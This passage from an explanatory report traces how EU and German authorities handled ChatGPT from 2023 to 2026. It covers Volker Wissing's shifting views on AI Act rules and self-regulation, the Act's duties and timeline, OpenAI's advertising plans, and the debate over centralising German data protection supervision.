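The rules on transferring data to the United States and China also differed. In July 2023 the European Commission recognised data protection at American companies that join a certification scheme, as LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz explains. Companies outside the scheme still need other safeguards, so the decision did not automatically clear OpenAI, but it made a general objection to transfers to the United States much weaker than the objection to transfers to China.

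### Advertising in ChatGPT, autumn 2026

In early October 2026 the authorities of Lower Saxony and Hamburg published advice about OpenAI's plan to introduce personalised advertising in the EU, according to *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026), the newsletter of the German data protection foundation Stiftung Datenschutz. The law professor Moritz Hennemann took over Kelber's former post as federal commissioner in the same week, but this guidance again came from the states.

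The advertising is to appear in the free version and in ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription. OpenAI will build profiles of users only if they opt in, drawing on their past and current chats, device information and use of the service. It did not require an opt-in for training its models, which it based on legitimate interest.

Consent makes the legal basis clearer but leaves some problems unsolved. People tell chatbots about illnesses, relationships and political views, so the profiles could include the special categories of data that the second questionnaire had asked about. Consent must be explicit for these categories. A user who describes a friend's illness cannot consent on the friend's behalf.

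The two authorities' advice does not bind OpenAI, and an order to change the advertising would ordinarily have to come through the Irish authority. German users can refuse personalised advertising, but they will see advertisements either way. OpenAI says it will select advertisements for those who refuse without using a profile. According to Stiftung Datenschutz, it will still use the content of the current chat and basic details such as the user's general location.

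## Wissing's alternative: quick European rules and unified supervision, 2023 to 2026

### From speed to precision

Two weeks after his newspaper interview, Wissing repeated his call for quick AI rules at a meeting of digital ministers from the G7 group of industrial democracies, held in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, still had to agree on a text.

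The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that Parliament and Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind ChatGPT runs on. In November 2023 this chapter became the main point of dispute. Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies building these models. Germany, France and Italy proposed that the companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They argued that the risk lies in how people use a model, not in the model itself.

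Wissing called the three countries' agreement a "great success" at the government's digital conference in Jena that month. According to *Wissing warns Europe against too much AI regulation*, he said Europe must not signal that it wanted to be the most strictly regulated market, because AI developers would then move to places with lower standards. A few days later, Table.Media's *Wissing: standardizers should regulate AI models* (2023) reported that he wanted standards bodies to set the rules for models. These are private organisations in which experts, many from industry, agree on technical specifications. They can revise them without a new law, which helps when the technology changes quickly.

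A good argument against self-regulation was that a small company building a product on someone else's model cannot see how that model was trained, so it carries the legal risk alone if the model's maker has no duties. Kelber had complained about this problem under data protection law in May. By supporting self-regulation, Wissing also risked delaying the law he had wanted quickly. Table.Media wrote that the dispute over models could derail the negotiations.

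By December he had changed his mind about speed. *Wissing on the regulation of AI* quotes him in Brussels before a meeting with other EU ministers, probably the one on 5 December: "Precision and international coordination take precedence over speed." He warned that a mistake could mean Europe had to import the technology instead of mastering it. Bitkom's *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023), which summarises a podcast published on 1 December, reports that he compared this with Europe's dependence on imported medicines during the pandemic. He did not want a race to regulate or to deregulate.

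In April, Wissing had used the same fear of dependence to argue for quick rules. The change is understandable, since no country had followed Italy and companies could now estimate the costs of a detailed text. But it weakens his earlier argument, because he had offered quick European rules as the alternative to national bans.

The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023. They kept binding duties for model providers and allowed companies to use a code of practice to show that they comply. Wissing therefore did not get the self-regulation he wanted, although the code of practice kept part of the idea.

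In 2024 Wissing spoke more favourably of state control. In Steiner's interview *Volker Wissing*, for the computer magazine c't, he recalled that before the financial crisis people had trusted banks to regulate themselves and had relied on triple-A ratings. He said the state should understand and supervise AI rather than merely watch it, and should set up a certification system. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for self-regulation a few months earlier.

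After the Act came into force, Wissing told the German Press Agency (dpa) that he would have liked it to be friendlier to innovation, but that "a compromise is better than no regulation at all". In the same report, *Wissing: AI law could have been more innovation-friendly*, he said that start-ups want to develop technology, not employ lawyers, and that developers would avoid Europe if they could never be sure they were acting legally.

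### What the AI Act requires of ChatGPT

OpenAI has duties under the Act both as the maker of its models and as the provider of ChatGPT. For every general-purpose model, Article 53 requires the maker to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
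- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Additional duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those so capable that a failure or misuse could harm people across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in April 2023, above that threshold. The maker of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

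The labelling rules in Article 50 apply to the service. Users must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The provider must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that other software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. A similar duty covers AI-written texts on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

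The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties for models. It also has powers over services, such as ChatGPT, that are built on the same company's model. The Commission can fine a model's maker up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is slightly less than the GDPR's maximum.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The law Wissing wanted instead of bans can therefore lead to a model being taken off the market across the whole EU at once, though it spares providers separate orders from each country.

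Even if the Act had already applied in March 2023, the Garante could have issued the same order, because the Act leaves the GDPR in force. The summary of training content shows which sources a company used, but not whether the company had a legal basis for using the personal data in them. The Act also gives people no way to correct ChatGPT's output about them.

### "Not years again"

On 16 April 2023 Wissing had demanded that European regulation must not take years again. The proposal was already almost two years old.

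| Step | Date | Time since the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Parliament and Council | 8 December 2023 | almost 8 months |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 1 year, 3 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 2 years, 3 months |
| Enforcement of these duties begins | 2 August 2026 | 3 years, 3 months |
| Marking of generated content begins for existing services | 2 December 2026 | 3 years, 7 months |
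| Last rules for high-risk systems begin | 2 August 2028 | 5 years, 3 months |

The politicians met Wissing's demand in that they agreed on rules within eight months, but the rules took years to take effect for ChatGPT users. OpenAI had no duties under the model chapter until August 2025, and for another year the Commission could not fine a company that ignored them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By comparison, the Garante took four weeks to obtain changes from OpenAI, though not all the changes it had asked for.

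Delays in the technical standards also weaken the case for Wissing's proposal of November 2023. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver specifications for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's researchers. By then the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models and was referring companies to the code of practice. It might have requested them sooner if the law had depended on them, but it is doubtful that the standards bodies would have produced rules for ChatGPT any faster than legislators did.

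The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because of the missing standards. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed most rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They also banned apps that create fake nude pictures of real people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), which announced Parliament's approval of the package in June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The start date for enforcement for general-purpose models did not change.

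In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Her criticism resembles Wissing's from 2024. The delay gives companies longer to prepare, but it does not address his concern that developers need legal certainty, because the technical details of the requirements are still largely unwritten.

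Germany was late too, missing the August 2025 deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities. In the c't interview a year earlier, Wissing had named his choice, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, post and energy. But the governing coalition broke up in November 2024, and he left office in May 2025. The Bundestag took up the new government's bill on 11 June 2026, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported its adoption the next day.

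Schäfer reports in *Bundesnetzagentur* that the law came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. The agency now monitors AI systems on the German market and is also meant to promote innovation. It handles complaints about breaches of the Act, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. A German user can therefore complain to it about ChatGPT, but the AI Office makes the decisions about OpenAI's models. Kelber had offered in 2023 to have data protection authorities take on parts of AI supervision, but the government gave the central role to the agency Wissing had favoured.

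### One supervisor for companies

Wissing also complained in April 2023 that the state data protection authorities reached different decisions, and asked for a stronger body above them. His coalition drafted a bill to give the Data Protection Conference a basis in federal law, but the bill lapsed when the coalition fell apart. The next government, of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, promised in its 2025 coalition agreement to concentrate the supervision of companies "in the interest of business". That September, Dachwitz (2025) described proposals from the Social Democrats and the state authorities in *Kommt der Kahlschlag?*. The Christian Democrats had not yet revealed theirs.

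In December 2025 the federal government and the states agreed to complete a reform by the end of 2027, but they have since proposed opposite models. In July 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, introduced a bill that would keep the state authorities but make one authority's findings on a case binding on all the others. On 2 December 2026 the federal cabinet adopted a two-page plan to transfer the supervision of business "as completely as possible" to the federal commissioner. The states would continue to supervise their own public bodies and non-commercial organisations such as clubs. *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes both proposals.

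The government's reasons are close to Wissing's. According to Knauth (2026), in *Kabinettsbeschluss*, it argues that sixteen authorities interpret and enforce the law differently, and that coordinating them burdens companies and inhibits innovation. Bitkom, which had attacked Kelber in 2023 for starting a debate about bans, now supports giving his former office power over most of Bitkom's members. In *Bündelung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), it says that 93% of German companies consider a reform of supervision necessary. That figure does not measure how many prefer the government's model to the Bundesrat's.

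The state commissioners call the plan legally untenable and expensive, and expect considerable legal uncertainty during the transition. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026), they prefer the Bundesrat's approach. Some of the problems are real, although the commissioners have an obvious interest in keeping their responsibilities. The government believes it can pass the reform without the Bundesrat's consent, which the states may well contest. The line between commercial and non-commercial bodies is also unclear, as with a club that runs a business.

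It is unclear how many staff the enlarged federal office would need. The state commissioners have spoken of growth from 430 to about 900 posts, whereas Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, who succeeded Kelber, estimated that it would need between the high tens and the low hundreds of extra staff. The cabinet's plan gives no figure and depends on funding. Dachwitz (2026) argues in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* that centralisation would weaken supervision if the office had too few staff.

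Under the cabinet's model, Kelber could have issued a nationwide order against OpenAI himself in April 2023. The reform would not make this possible for ChatGPT now, because the Irish authority has become the lead supervisor for OpenAI. The reform would matter for German companies and for foreign providers without an establishment in the EU, such as DeepSeek.

Specht-Riemenschneider's successor, Moritz Hennemann, said at his first press conference, on 6 October 2026, that the centralisation was "expedient" provided his office received enough staff. He wanted to supervise "neither particularly hard nor particularly laxly", according to Dachwitz's *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (2026). He also welcomed reform of the GDPR, which he hoped would remove legal uncertainty about AI training. The EU was still negotiating changes to the GDPR in another part of the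 omnibus package.

dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) reported the same day, in its headline, that Hennemann thought AI also needed stop signs. The worries he voiced were about two government bills, not about the centralisation of supervision or about ChatGPT. He had constitutional doubts about a reform of the intelligence services that would take supervisory powers away from his office, and he criticised plans to weaken freedom of information. His remark about stop signs fits his general view that data protection law allows data to flow but also forbids some uses.

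### Testing Wissing's predictions

Wissing predicted in April 2023 that people would not want to give up the technology, and in Germany he was right. *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, cites a survey from early 2023 in which a tenth of respondents had tried ChatGPT and only 3% used it regularly. In a more recent YouGov survey, about 39% used ChatGPT or another chatbot weekly and 17% daily. The surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not give an exact growth rate, but the increase is far too large to be explained by the different questions alone.

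In May 2025 OpenAI said that Germany had more ChatGPT users than any other European country. It gave no figure, and Germany also has the largest population in the EU. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, 96% of people aged 16 to 19 had used generative AI, compared with only 18% of those aged 60 to 69.

Companies have been more hesitant. The foundation cites estimates that 23% to 48% of them use generative AI, often still as an experiment. It says this is partly because they need reliable and legally secure applications but do not know how a model was trained or where its data came from. Wissing was right that legal uncertainty holds companies back. But some of that uncertainty concerns the questions about training data that the Garante and the German authorities put to OpenAI, which leaving ChatGPT online did not answer.

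Wissing's warning about what would happen if every European country followed Italy was never tested, because no other EU country blocked ChatGPT. Much of what he feared happened anyway. At the end of 2026, American companies offer the strongest models and Chinese companies offer the best downloadable ones.

Bans therefore cannot be the main cause of Europe's dependence. Imanol Schlag, who helped lead the development of the Swiss language model Apertus, told the foundation that the big companies' main advantage was computing power, which witnesses in the Bundestag had also pointed to in 2023. He did not think European researchers lacked know-how. As a researcher at a public university, he stands to benefit from more public computing centres.

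Bans could still have done harm. A long block across the whole EU might have kept companies from gaining experience with the technology, and nobody can count the companies that founders would have started in Europe if they had not feared a block. Comparing Italy with Germany is little help, because Italy's block lasted only four weeks and the two countries differ in many other ways that affect their AI industries. A fair test would compare otherwise similar European countries with and without long blocks, but no such comparison has been possible since April 2023.
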